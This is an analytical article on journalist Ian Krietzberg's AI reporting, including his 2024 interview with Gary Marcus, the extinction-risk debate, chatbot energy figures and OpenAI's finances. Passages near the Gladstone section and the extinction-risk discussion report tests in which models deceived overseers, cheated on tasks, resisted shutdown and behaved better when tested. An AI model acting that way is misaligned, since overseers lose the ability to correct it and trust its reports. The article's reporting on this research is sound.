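# Ian Krietzberg's interviews with Gary Marcus and other AI critics and researchers

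## Krietzberg's career and the three camps of his early AI stories

Ian Krietzberg is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence for Puck, a subscription outlet with newsletters on business, politics and media. He started on the subject in 2023 at TheStreet, a financial news site, then edited The Deep View, a daily AI newsletter, before Puck hired him in 2025. In all three jobs he has relied on academics, AI ethics researchers and industry critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for many of his stories, and not all of what they told him has held up.

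Krietzberg says he began writing professionally in high school, and he edited The Signal, the student newspaper of the College of New Jersey, until May 2022. He wrote for the local-news network Patch and for CNBC, then joined TheStreet in April 2023. There he covered AI companies, safety, regulation and ethics, as well as Elon Musk's businesses, according to Roush (2024), in *Tech reporter Krietzberg departs TheStreet for new opportunity*. He left after a year to become editor-in-chief of The Deep View, where he also hosted an interview podcast, The Deep View: Conversations. He says both roles ended in May 2025. By 27 June, Puck had introduced him as its newest author in a podcast episode, *A.I. Panic Disorder* (2025). He calls himself Puck's first AI correspondent, and he writes its twice-weekly newsletter The Hidden Layer. He was still at Puck in March 2026, when Roush (2026), in *Krietzberg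 on approaching the AI beat with skepticism*, relayed a description of him as a reporter who often turns to academics.

Krietzberg came to AI as something of a generalist. *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2025) describes his job at TheStreet as covering tech and trending news. He started it while the beat was changing, a few weeks after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 and about a month before its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in the US Senate.

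### The spring of 2023

OpenAI had put ChatGPT online in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Goudarzi (2023), a sceptic writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that the models work by analysing patterns and have no actual understanding or knowledge. The technology was not especially new. An early version of the underlying model, GPT-3, came out in 2020 with many of the same capabilities, according to *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, a Freethink essay by an AI researcher. ChatGPT made the technology available for anybody to try, and in May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley said that a hearing on the subject would have been impossible a year earlier.

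That hearing took place on 16 May, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opening with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in his voice by cloning software trained on his floor speeches. The three witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus.

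Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, where he studied how children acquire language. He also founded two AI companies, Robust.AI and Geometric Intelligence, and Uber bought the latter. He had doubted for decades that neural networks alone could reason reliably, and ChatGPT's success made him one of the most sought-after critics of LLMs. He told the senators that he loved AI and was "increasingly worried".

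Much of Marcus's testimony concerned current harms, the damage that deployed AI already does, such as discrimination, misinformation, unlicensed use of creative work and energy use. He described a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, in which a chatbot accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He also said that an open-source language model seemed to have played a role in a person's decision to take their own life. He wanted independent scientists to evaluate systems before wide release, somewhat as clinical trials do for drugs, and suggested an international body for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Marcus and Altman both asked for a regulator devoted to AI, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of the technology.

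The larger fear came up indirectly. Blumenthal read out an old line of Altman's that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the committee what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

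Nobody in that exchange quite spelled out extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The worry is usually about AI far more capable than the chatbots of 2023, and often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work people can do. Definitions of AGI vary, and so did guesses about when it would arrive. Marcus told the senators it might be fifty years away.

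Two weeks later Altman signed a much blunter statement, a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. The sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, so people who thought extinction unlikely but worth guarding against could sign alongside people who expected it.

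### Three camps, one interview

TheStreet published Krietzberg's story "Artificial Intelligence Isn't Going to Kill Everyone (At Least Not Right Away)" by 18 June 2023, within three weeks of the statement. The story sorts the experts into "doomers", critics who reject the talk of doom, and an unnamed middle group.

The doomers take extinction risk seriously enough to want governments to act on it. In June 2023 they were mainly the Center for AI Safety and the people who had signed its one-sentence statement. It isn't clear that anyone from this camp spoke to Krietzberg for the story. The label also oversimplifies their views. Altman had just told the Senate that the benefits of OpenAI's released tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed malicious use and misinformation in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* as immediate problems to tackle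 along with the distant risk of extinction.

To represent the critics, Krietzberg quoted the DAIR Institute, a research group that computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to study and prevent harm from AI. The institute criticized "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of deployed systems. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and it leads some adherents to put preventing extinction ahead of nearly everything else.

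These words are second-hand and respond to a different document. *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) shows that Gebru and three co-authors were replying to a March 2023 open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* dates their reply to 31 March, two months before the extinction statement was published. The co-authors were the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell. All three had written a well-known paper on language models with Gebru, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots".

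The mismatch matters less because the objection applies more or less equally to the May statement. But more recent comments were easy to find. On the day the Center published the statement, Bender wrote on Twitter that people should worry about "real harms" and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported the post. In another post that day, which Goudarzi quoted, Bender listed the harms as data theft, profligate energy use, the scaling of biases and the pollution of the information ecosystem. The longtermism line has none of this detail and, taken alone, omits what the four authors supported. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, which readers could have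 weighed against the doomers' call for global action.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University in Massachusetts who has written a book on algorithms and fake news, represents the middle camp. He is the only expert whom Krietzberg clearly interviewed, and he gets most of the space. This makes the debate lopsided, because Giansiracusa can explain himself to a reporter, while the doomers and the critics appear only through statements made for other occasions. His view is a good deal closer to the critics', since he shares their doubt about extinction and their wish to talk about something else. Calling it the middle also helps him, because it makes his view sound more moderate than the other two.

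Marcus would have been harder to place in one of the three camps. At the hearing he had focused on current harms, as the critics do, and had called AGI a distant prospect. He had also asked for a global institution devoted to AI safety, arguing that nobody could guarantee that the systems already on sale were safe.

### Giansiracusa's argument

Giansiracusa argued that existing AI gives no basis for extrapolating to mass death, and that a fixation on extinction hides the technology's benefits. He also thought people would think more clearly about AI if they treated it as automation, or as "social media 2.0".

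The first point has to support the headline, and it is weaker than it looks. People who worry about extinction are not extrapolating from past deaths. Their claim is about systems much stronger than GPT-4, and the lack of deaths so far is little evidence about those. Nobody had died from a nuclear weapon in 1940 either. Hendrycks made a weaker comparison to pandemics, which he said "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", but earlier pandemics had killed millions and epidemiologists had a long record to reason from. The nuclear case is closer, but physicists in 1940 had calculated what a chain reaction would release, and the signatories of the Center's one-sentence statement in May 2023 had nothing comparable.

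If Marcus was right about the suicide he described to the Senate, AI had already contributed to at least one death. But such a death is a current harm, not a step toward extinction, so Giansiracusa could have accepted Marcus's account without changing his own argument.

A narrower version of Giansiracusa's point holds. If no one can extrapolate from present systems, estimates of the risk of extinction have little basis. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put that risk at between 10% and 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". However, if the evidence is too weak to forecast catastrophe, it is also too weak to support Giansiracusa's forecast that AI "isn't going to kill everyone".

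His second point resembles the critics' complaint, except that he thought talk of extinction distracted from AI's benefits rather than its harms. The Senate hearing, held two weeks before the statement, gives little support to either version. Altman, the most prominent of the people warning about AI, spent a good part of his testimony promoting it, including the hope of curing cancer and an app that was using GPT-4 to help visually impaired people. The senators asked about jobs, elections and personal data, and Blumenthal turned a sentence about the end of humanity into a question about employment. The hearing cannot show how the statement affected public debate afterwards, but talk of extinction did not crowd out other topics there.

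The comparisons in the third point were more useful. Treating AI as automation means asking which tasks it takes over, who loses by it and how fast, and governments have faced these questions before. Altman had argued similarly at the hearing, where he called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks and not at whole jobs. Marcus, however, warned the senators against relying on history. He said new technologies had always brought new professions, but he expected this one to be different in the long run, and he did not know whether that meant ten years or a hundred.

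The phrase "social media 2.0" reflected a concern that was already strong in Washington. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media, and Marcus said that "we acted too slowly". Fortune drew the same comparison in its report on the extinction statement, whose author was more worried about AI damaging society and young people's mental health than about it causing human extinction. There was also some early evidence for the concern. Marcus gave the senators a paper, not yet peer reviewed, which found that talking with an opinionated language model shifts users' views, perhaps without their noticing. Hawley cited research in which a model adapted to a group's media diet could predict how that group would answer surveys, and he asked how a campaign might use such a model. The phrase suggests these harms of mass persuasion, which people can take seriously without believing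 in AGI.

Both comparisons are limited because people run automation and social media, and the harm comes from how they run them. Extinction risk concerns systems that pursue goals on their own, and there were small signs of these even in 2023. Marcus told the Senate about AutoGPT, a program that people outside OpenAI had built within weeks of GPT-4's release. It had direct access to the internet and could write source code, and he feared drastic consequences for security.

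That part of the argument has changed the most in the three years since. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities are a better test than a death count because researchers can check each one as it develops. Axios also describes recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, so the qualification in Krietzberg's headline, "At Least Not Right Away", has held up.

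The main clause is easier to challenge than it was in June 2023, when a reader could attribute the warnings to executives with something to sell. Freethink argued then that companies had commercial incentives to manufacture fear. That charge is harder to bring against Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 to sound the alarm and wrote that the fear was no marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within the next decade. That number is as much a guess as Hinton's. Hubinger's other remark is harder to dismiss because it concerns his own field. He said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned and is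 not clearly on course to find one.

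## Ethics researchers and academics in TheStreet, 2023 to March 2024

On 18 June 2023 TheStreet ran Krietzberg's story about a current harm of AI, the energy and water that ChatGPT uses. The Baker City Herald carried a syndicated copy, *Here's The Steep, Invisible Cost Of Using AI Models Like ChatGPT* (2023). Altman had told the Senate that AI might one day help to solve climate change. Krietzberg wrote that LLMs are "actually part of the problem", relying mainly on Sasha Luccioni, a computer scientist who measures the carbon footprint of AI models.

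Luccioni thought AI could do a lot for the climate, provided the models were small. A small neural network can spot forest fires in satellite data, and running it takes little energy. LLMs need far more computing power and "don't really have a positive climate side", she said. She also complained that companies that had once used a separate model for each task were now putting an LLM behind everything "just because it's trendy". She had made the same case in April, in Marketplace's *AI's carbon footprint is growing. Is it worth it?* (2023), using web search as her example. She said search engines already ran on small, efficient models, and a model 1,000 times bigger would not make the results 1,000 times better.

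Krietzberg introduced her as "a leading researcher in ethical AI" but didn't mention that she worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to the story, Hugging Face also built Bloom, the model she had measured. The company stood to gain if customers chose small open models over ChatGPT. That doesn't undermine her measurements, since she had published her method, but readers would have wanted to know where she worked.

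### The energy behind a prompt

Luccioni could not measure ChatGPT because OpenAI did not disclose how big the model was or where it ran. Bloom was the nearest substitute, an open model about the size of GPT-3. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, ran it on a rented Google Cloud machine with 16 graphics chips and tracked its consumption for about 18 days. Bloom used 914 kWh of electricity, emitted 340 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent and answered 230,768 requests. Krietzberg printed the totals without doing the division:

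- 914,000 Wh ÷ 230,768 requests ≈ 4 Wh per request
- 340,000 g ÷ 230,768 requests ≈ 1.5 g per request

The four watt-hours Bloom used per request would run a 100-watt television for less than two and a half minutes. Luccioni and colleagues estimated that about 75% of that energy kept the model in memory. Without that share, a request would use about 1 Wh. Requests came in every six or seven seconds on average, and the machine handled each one separately instead of in batches. A busy service spreads the fixed energy use over many more requests, so Bloom was a poor guide to ChatGPT's energy use per request even in 2023.

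The story also cites an estimate by the Danish data scientist Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen, who extrapolated from Bloom and calculated that ChatGPT used between 1.2 million and 23.4 million kWh in January 2023. Krietzberg compared this with the 886 kWh that an average American household used in a month. ChatGPT, with 100 million monthly users, therefore drew about as much electricity as 1,400 to 26,000 homes, which is less alarming than the comparison with a single household. The water figure also looks smaller in household terms, since the 700,000 litres that training GPT-3 could consume is what one American household uses in about 20 months.

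Developers have since published their own figures. In June 2025 Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, in a blog post that Willison (2025) quotes, but he didn't explain how he got the number. Two months later Google published a figure with its method. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that serve its Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, about a sixteenth of Bloom's figure. They counted cooling and other building overhead, which the Bloom figure omits, so the real gap is if anything wider. Idle machines accounted for only 10% of Google's total.

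The carbon figures are harder to compare because Google's is reduced to account for the clean electricity the company buys. Google's figure is 0.03 g per prompt, about a fiftieth of Bloom's 1.5 g. With that reduction, Google's electricity emits 94 g per kWh, compared with 345 g for the grids its data centres use. At the higher rate, a prompt's electricity would emit about 0.08 g, or an eighteenth of Bloom's figure. The French developer Mistral reported 1.14 g for a typical response from its assistant, which is not far below Bloom's figure.

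Elsworth and colleagues chose a median for Google's figure because a small share of very heavy prompts would pull up the average. The median fairly describes a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total consumption. The Decoder, a German AI news site, objected that the comparison with nine seconds of television drew attention away from the billions of prompts people send every day.

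The story's numbers are a poor guide to the energy used by an ordinary chat in 2026. Luccioni's worry about LLMs spreading into everything has held up better, because people now use them for tasks that take much more energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and put a short chat answer at 0.34 Wh. An answer from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, came to 4.7 Wh, more than Bloom used per request. A task given to a coding agent, which calls a model many times, came to about 150 Wh. The agent figure rests on a single analyst's estimate, but even the low end of its range, 60 Wh, is 15 times Bloom's figure.

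The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes energy per AI task as falling at an unprecedented rate, yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Luccioni's complaint about secrecy still mostly holds, since Bahi found per-query disclosures from only Google, OpenAI and Mistral, and Mistral's covers emissions and water but not energy.

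Some evidence supports Luccioni's view that LLMs do little for the climate. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) and other campaign groups published a study by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi, who could not find one case where ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. The groups presumably hoped he would find none, and a search for verified cuts will miss indirect gains, such as those from an engineer using an LLM to write the code for one of Luccioni's small models. Like Luccioni, Joshi distinguished generative AI from the lighter models that forecast wind. Altman had also been talking about what AI could do "one day", while Luccioni's reply was about the models of 2023.

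According to Goldman's *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that* (2026), she has since left Hugging Face and co-founded the Sustainable AI Group, which advises companies. She still recommends the simplest system that will do the job, though she accepts that efficiency alone may not be enough while demand keeps growing.

### A software executive and three ethicists

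Srinivas Mukkamala, whom Krietzberg quoted on inequality in 2023, was an executive at Ivanti, which sells software for managing and securing computers. Krietzberg's experts were not all academics or critics of the industry. Mukkamala's subject is close to Giansiracusa's idea of AI as automation. It is hard to reconcile with the complaint that AI is mostly hype, since a technology has to work fairly well to make some people much richer than others.

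In autumn 2023 Krietzberg turned to ethicists for a longer story, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: A Path Toward Responsible AI". It includes Gary Marcus only through a quotation from the *New York Times*. Nell Watson, an AI ethicist, was concerned about AI concentrating power. Brian Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, wanted to start with small ethical tasks. This is practical because a company can check a hiring tool for bias now, without settling what an ethical machine would be. But good behaviour on small tasks may not carry over to a system with far more freedom to act.

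Green also worried about power. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* includes his remark that the more power people have, the more they can misuse it, and that the harm "might just happen as a side effect". The doomers reason in much the same way that if accidental harm grows with power, the most powerful future systems deserve particular attention, whether or not anyone intends harm.

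Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who became a White House technology adviser in 2021, called the talk of extinction a ploy by some, a sincere belief for others and "a cynical tactic by even more", with "religious fervor" passing for rational thinking. He said there was "no science in X risk", or existential risk, and found arguments about future risks neither credible nor worth putting first. He wanted people to deal with the concrete harms already visible.

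### The Gladstone report

Krietzberg used that line again in March 2024. Gladstone AI, a small American firm, had just published a report that the US State Department commissioned for $250,000. It runs to nearly 300 pages and draws on more than 200 interviews. In it, Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall warned that people could turn AI into a weapon and that developers could lose control of much more advanced systems. TIME, which broke the news, ran the headline *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. Krietzberg chose "A lot of hype, but a good plan" for his story, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, which NJIT's press listing (2024) dates to 20 March.

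The expert was David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. He saw plenty of hype but also "a lot of real-world threats". He approved of the proposals to secure AI's supply chain and, in general, of the plan's five parts. He doubted that any government could really control AI, and he thought AGI was a long way off because current models hallucinate and show bias. When Krietzberg asked why not just shut AI down, Bader answered that by the same logic the country would have no cars or electricity.

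A summary box at the top of the story quotes Bader on both the hype and the threats, but his reasons come only near the end. In between, Krietzberg calls the report's reliance on AGI its "glaring hole". A pull quote follows with Venkatasubramanian's line about science, which he had said the year before and so could not have meant as a judgment of Gladstone's work. Krietzberg then quotes what Timnit Gebru told the *New Yorker*: "The same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom." She added that tech billionaires fund them all. Krietzberg labelled both quotations honestly and also quoted two supporters of the plan. But readers reach Bader's reasons only after two harsher critics have dismissed fears of extinction as unscientific or as the product of billionaires' funding.

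Gebru's charge fits Gladstone poorly, because the State Department paid for the report. Beall gave Krietzberg better grounds for suspicion by leaving the firm on publication day to start a political action committee on AI safety. Krietzberg also had a good objection to the report's odds. Gladstone had asked technical sources how likely AI was to have "global and irreversible effects", and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Harris later wrote on X that they had asked only "5-10" people. A range based on so few answers means very little, and the story gives no date by which the effects would have to happen.

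Other criticisms in the story are weaker. Krietzberg faulted the authors for ignoring current harms, although he wrote in his own summary that they warned about disinformation and cyberattacks. He also left out their most drastic proposal, that Congress outlaw training models above a certain level of computing power, possibly just above what GPT-4 needed. OODA Loop, a security news site, relays this proposal from the magazine's account. Leaving it out makes "a good plan" easier to agree with, and Bader, who wanted development to continue, might have been less generous about the proposal.

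| Story | Source | Affiliation | Main claim | First-hand or borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, June 2023 | Sasha Luccioni | Hugging Face | Small models can help the climate; LLMs mostly cost it | First-hand |
| Inequality, 2023 | Srinivas Mukkamala | Ivanti | AI could widen inequality | First-hand |
| Ethics, autumn 2023 | Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Brown University | Extinction risk has no science behind it | First-hand |
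| | Nell Watson | AI ethicist | AI may concentrate power | First-hand |
| | Brian Green | Santa Clara University | Start with small ethical tasks | First-hand |
| Gladstone, March 2024 | David Bader | NJIT | Much hype, some real threats, useful proposals | First-hand |
| | Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Brown University | As in autumn 2023 | Reused from 2023 |
| | Timnit Gebru | DAIR Institute | The same people sell utopia and doom | Borrowed from the *New Yorker* |

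### Is there science in extinction risk?

Scientists can study a disaster that has not happened, such as an extinction caused by AI, by studying its parts. In 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American engineers estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown from how often pumps, valves and operators fail. For AI, the equivalent questions would be whether a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, whether it hides this, and whether people can still stop it. Researchers can investigate all three using existing models.

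People were making this case when Krietzberg interviewed Venkatasubramanian. In *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, warned that more sophisticated systems might find ways around the measures meant to limit them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11* adds that developers might carry on regardless because each can think "if I don't build it, someone else will". A single cautious company therefore cannot stop the race.

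The Gladstone report conceded that it had no direct evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously. It had no direct evidence that one would behave safely either, so it relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Krietzberg presented this as a flaw. It is a flaw in a prediction of catastrophe, but a smaller one in an argument about whether developers should have to prove their systems safe. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a new drug is safe before they can sell it.

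Researchers have run many more such experiments since. In tests during 2025 and 2026, advanced models deceived the people overseeing them, cheated on tasks and sometimes acted to avoid being shut down. Some behaved better when they seemed to recognize a test, which makes good results harder to trust. Researchers had designed many of the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and none of it came close to killing anyone. Still, the malicious agents that Axios described in 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs outside staged tests, and sceptics can no longer call it all speculation, as they could in 2023.

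Venkatasubramanian's argument about probabilities was stronger. Nobody has failure rates for AI like those the reactor engineers had for valves, and the experiments do not show how a model that cheats on a task would end humanity. His case for putting current harms first depends on this lack of evidence. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which would outrank nearly every current harm without any appeal to longtermism. But if the 1% is a guess, so is the 80 million, and a slightly higher guess could justify almost any priority.

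An essay in TIME pointed out that independent audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control. A regulator could require both kinds of audit without first settling how likely extinction is, though the audits need different specialists and would still compete for money.

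## The long interview with Gary Marcus, September 2024

Gary Marcus appeared in Krietzberg's 2023 ethics story only through a line from the *New York Times*. A year later, Krietzberg interviewed him for 55 minutes as the first guest on The Deep View: Conversations. The Deep View's podcast feed (2026) dates the episode to 18 September 2024. Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* had come out the day before, according to *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024). They probably recorded the interview early in the month, since Marcus says the US election is two months off.

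In the transcript from The Deep View, Marcus recalled that he and Krietzberg first spoke around the time of the 2023 Senate hearing. He said everybody in that room had seemed to understand that AI needed rules, but then "nothing was really happening". A deepfake had briefly moved the US stock market, and researchers had found that chatbots respond differently to African-American English. He wrote the book to make the public angry enough to push for rules.

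### Rules and licences

Krietzberg brought up SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and the millions of dollars that opponents were spending to stop it. They argued that regulation stifles innovation, which Marcus called a lie. Governments regulate cars and drugs, he said, and the companies that make them have not given up. He thought that without regulation, people would not have been willing to fly on commercial airlines.

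The seatbelt also came up as an example of a law producing an invention, but Volvo put the three-point belt in its cars in 1959, nine years before the United States required belts in new ones. The law spread an invention that already existed. Marcus's examples show that industries can innovate under rules, not that rules make them innovate more. He made a better argument about AI itself, saying that nobody knows how to make these systems safe and that companies have little reason to find out unless a law gives them one.

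California's governor vetoed SB 1047 eleven days after the episode came out. Marcus was also right to expect little from Washington. He had warned that an executive order "can just vanish overnight", and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. In *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) was still complaining about the "free pass" AI companies had enjoyed under Trump.

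Marcus had also told Krietzberg that the next administration's AI policy would last, like Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. It is too early to know whether he was right. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres will take control of Congress early in 2027.

Marcus used music as his model for handling copyright in AI. Around 2000, people got songs free through Napster, a file-sharing service, until a court insisted on licences. Listeners now pay about ten dollars a month for nearly all music, and musicians get something, though less than before. Marcus thought AI companies could likewise license their training data and charge a little more. He suggested that consumers boycott image generators until the companies licensed the data.

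The comparison is weaker for training than for piracy, because Napster users got whole songs and a model doesn't usually reproduce whole books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California made roughly this distinction, ruling that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. Marcus was right that AI companies could be made to pay, but the ruling did not create the general licensing requirement he wanted.

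### Diminishing returns and neurosymbolic AI

Krietzberg told Marcus there was "a decent amount of evidence" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was hitting a wall. Marcus preferred to call it diminishing returns. He said progress had been spectacular from 2020 to 2023 and incremental since. He said OpenAI had trained GPT-4 more than two years earlier and kept giving its successors other names because none was good enough to be called GPT-5. Video generation was improving, he said, but he saw "at best diminishing returns" on reliability and reasoning. He did consider hallucination a wall, and gave the example of a chatbot that claimed he had a pet chicken named Henrietta.

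OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September, probably between the recording and the broadcast, and neither man mentions it. A reasoning model can improve by working longer on each problem, so it could get better even if Marcus was right that increasing size alone was producing smaller gains. That claim about size is still arguable. Marcus also thought that LLMs were good for "brainstorming and autocomplete" and had more or less stalled on reasoning. His claim about reasoning has proved wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

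The complaint about reliability has held up better. Martindale (2026) writes in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that the model still has "many of the usual weaknesses" on benchmarks.

Marcus's remedy was neurosymbolic AI, which combines the pattern learning of neural networks with reasoning based on explicit symbols and rules. He explained it using a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick, automatic thought, such as recognizing a friend's face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thought, such as working out 17 × 24. Marcus said that neural networks are good at System 1 thinking and older, rule-based programs are fairly good at System 2, but that nobody had a good way for the two to communicate.

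Marcus said that even a working bridge between the two systems would need a great deal of knowledge in a form that machines can use, and a way to turn a real scene into a model of what is in it and how it works. Nobody knew a general method for that. He also told Communications of the ACM that combining the two systems would not be enough by itself. In the podcast, his best existing example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. He described it as a hybrid carefully engineered for one problem, and he wanted more money to go to such tools. He complained that seven companies were instead all running the same experiment.

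Marcus had no doubt that AGI is possible, since the brain is an information processor and there must be some way to build another. He compared the field to Leonardo da Vinci imagining a helicopter without the engines or materials to make one. The comparison supports the possibility of AGI but gives no indication of when it will arrive. Marcus was sure it would arrive within 200 years and thought 20 years was quite possible.

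Marcus was much firmer about the near term. Elon Musk had predicted AGI by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet against it, which a friend raised to ten million. Musk never replied, but Marcus would have won the bet. He was nearly as dismissive of people who predicted AGI for 2027, which hasn't started yet.

### The bubble

Marcus expected LLMs to survive as useful, cheap tools, but he expected the valuations of the companies behind them to collapse. He compared LLMs to a power screwdriver whose inventor thinks it will build the whole house. He said investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion and somebody was about to invest at a valuation of $100 billion. The company had revenue of about $2 billion a year and had never turned a profit. It might have to spend $20 billion a year to stay ahead of Meta, which was giving its models away.

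- $100 billion ÷ $2 billion = 50 times yearly revenue
- $20 billion − $2 billion = an $18 billion loss each year

Marcus then imagined OpenAI running short of money the following year and selling shares at a valuation of $50 billion. An investor who had paid $10 billion for a tenth of the company at the earlier, higher valuation would then hold a stake worth $5 billion. If the $50 billion included, say, $10 billion of new cash, the older shares would total $40 billion and the investor's stake would be worth $4 billion. Marcus expected much of the loss to fall on people with pensions, because early employees would have sold some shares by then and fund managers would have taken their cut.

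Investors did the opposite two weeks after the episode, when OpenAI raised money at a $157 billion valuation. By December 2026 it was seeking up to $20 billion more at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unverified figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026). Its revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that revenue was running at $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026.

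| | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's example, September 2024 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 50 |
| Funding round, October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.7 billion | 42 |
| Target, December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

OpenAI is asking for a lower price relative to its sales than the one Marcus thought absurd. The last row is slightly favorable to the company, because the $50 billion projects recent sales over a full year, and Landymore relays a report that OpenAI was struggling to close the round. Still, the price would have to fall about 94% from the target before someone who bought in October 2024 had lost half their investment, ignoring the effect of newly issued shares. Marcus's forecast of a collapse within a year or so was wrong.

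He came much closer on the losses. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Subtracting revenue leaves a loss of about $21 billion, not far from Marcus's $18 billion. Zitron puts the loss at $38.5 billion, which presumably includes charges outside normal operations. Marcus had underestimated both OpenAI's revenue and its spending, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

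*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.60 in 2025. At that rate of improvement, a profit is a long way off. Marcus was right to ask whether OpenAI will ever make one, which is still an open question.

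Anthropic's accounts are harder to interpret. Tangermann reports that the company lost $42 billion in 2025, while its revenue grew twelvefold. Most of that loss cannot have come from operations, because Landymore puts Anthropic's total operating losses to date below $13.5 billion.

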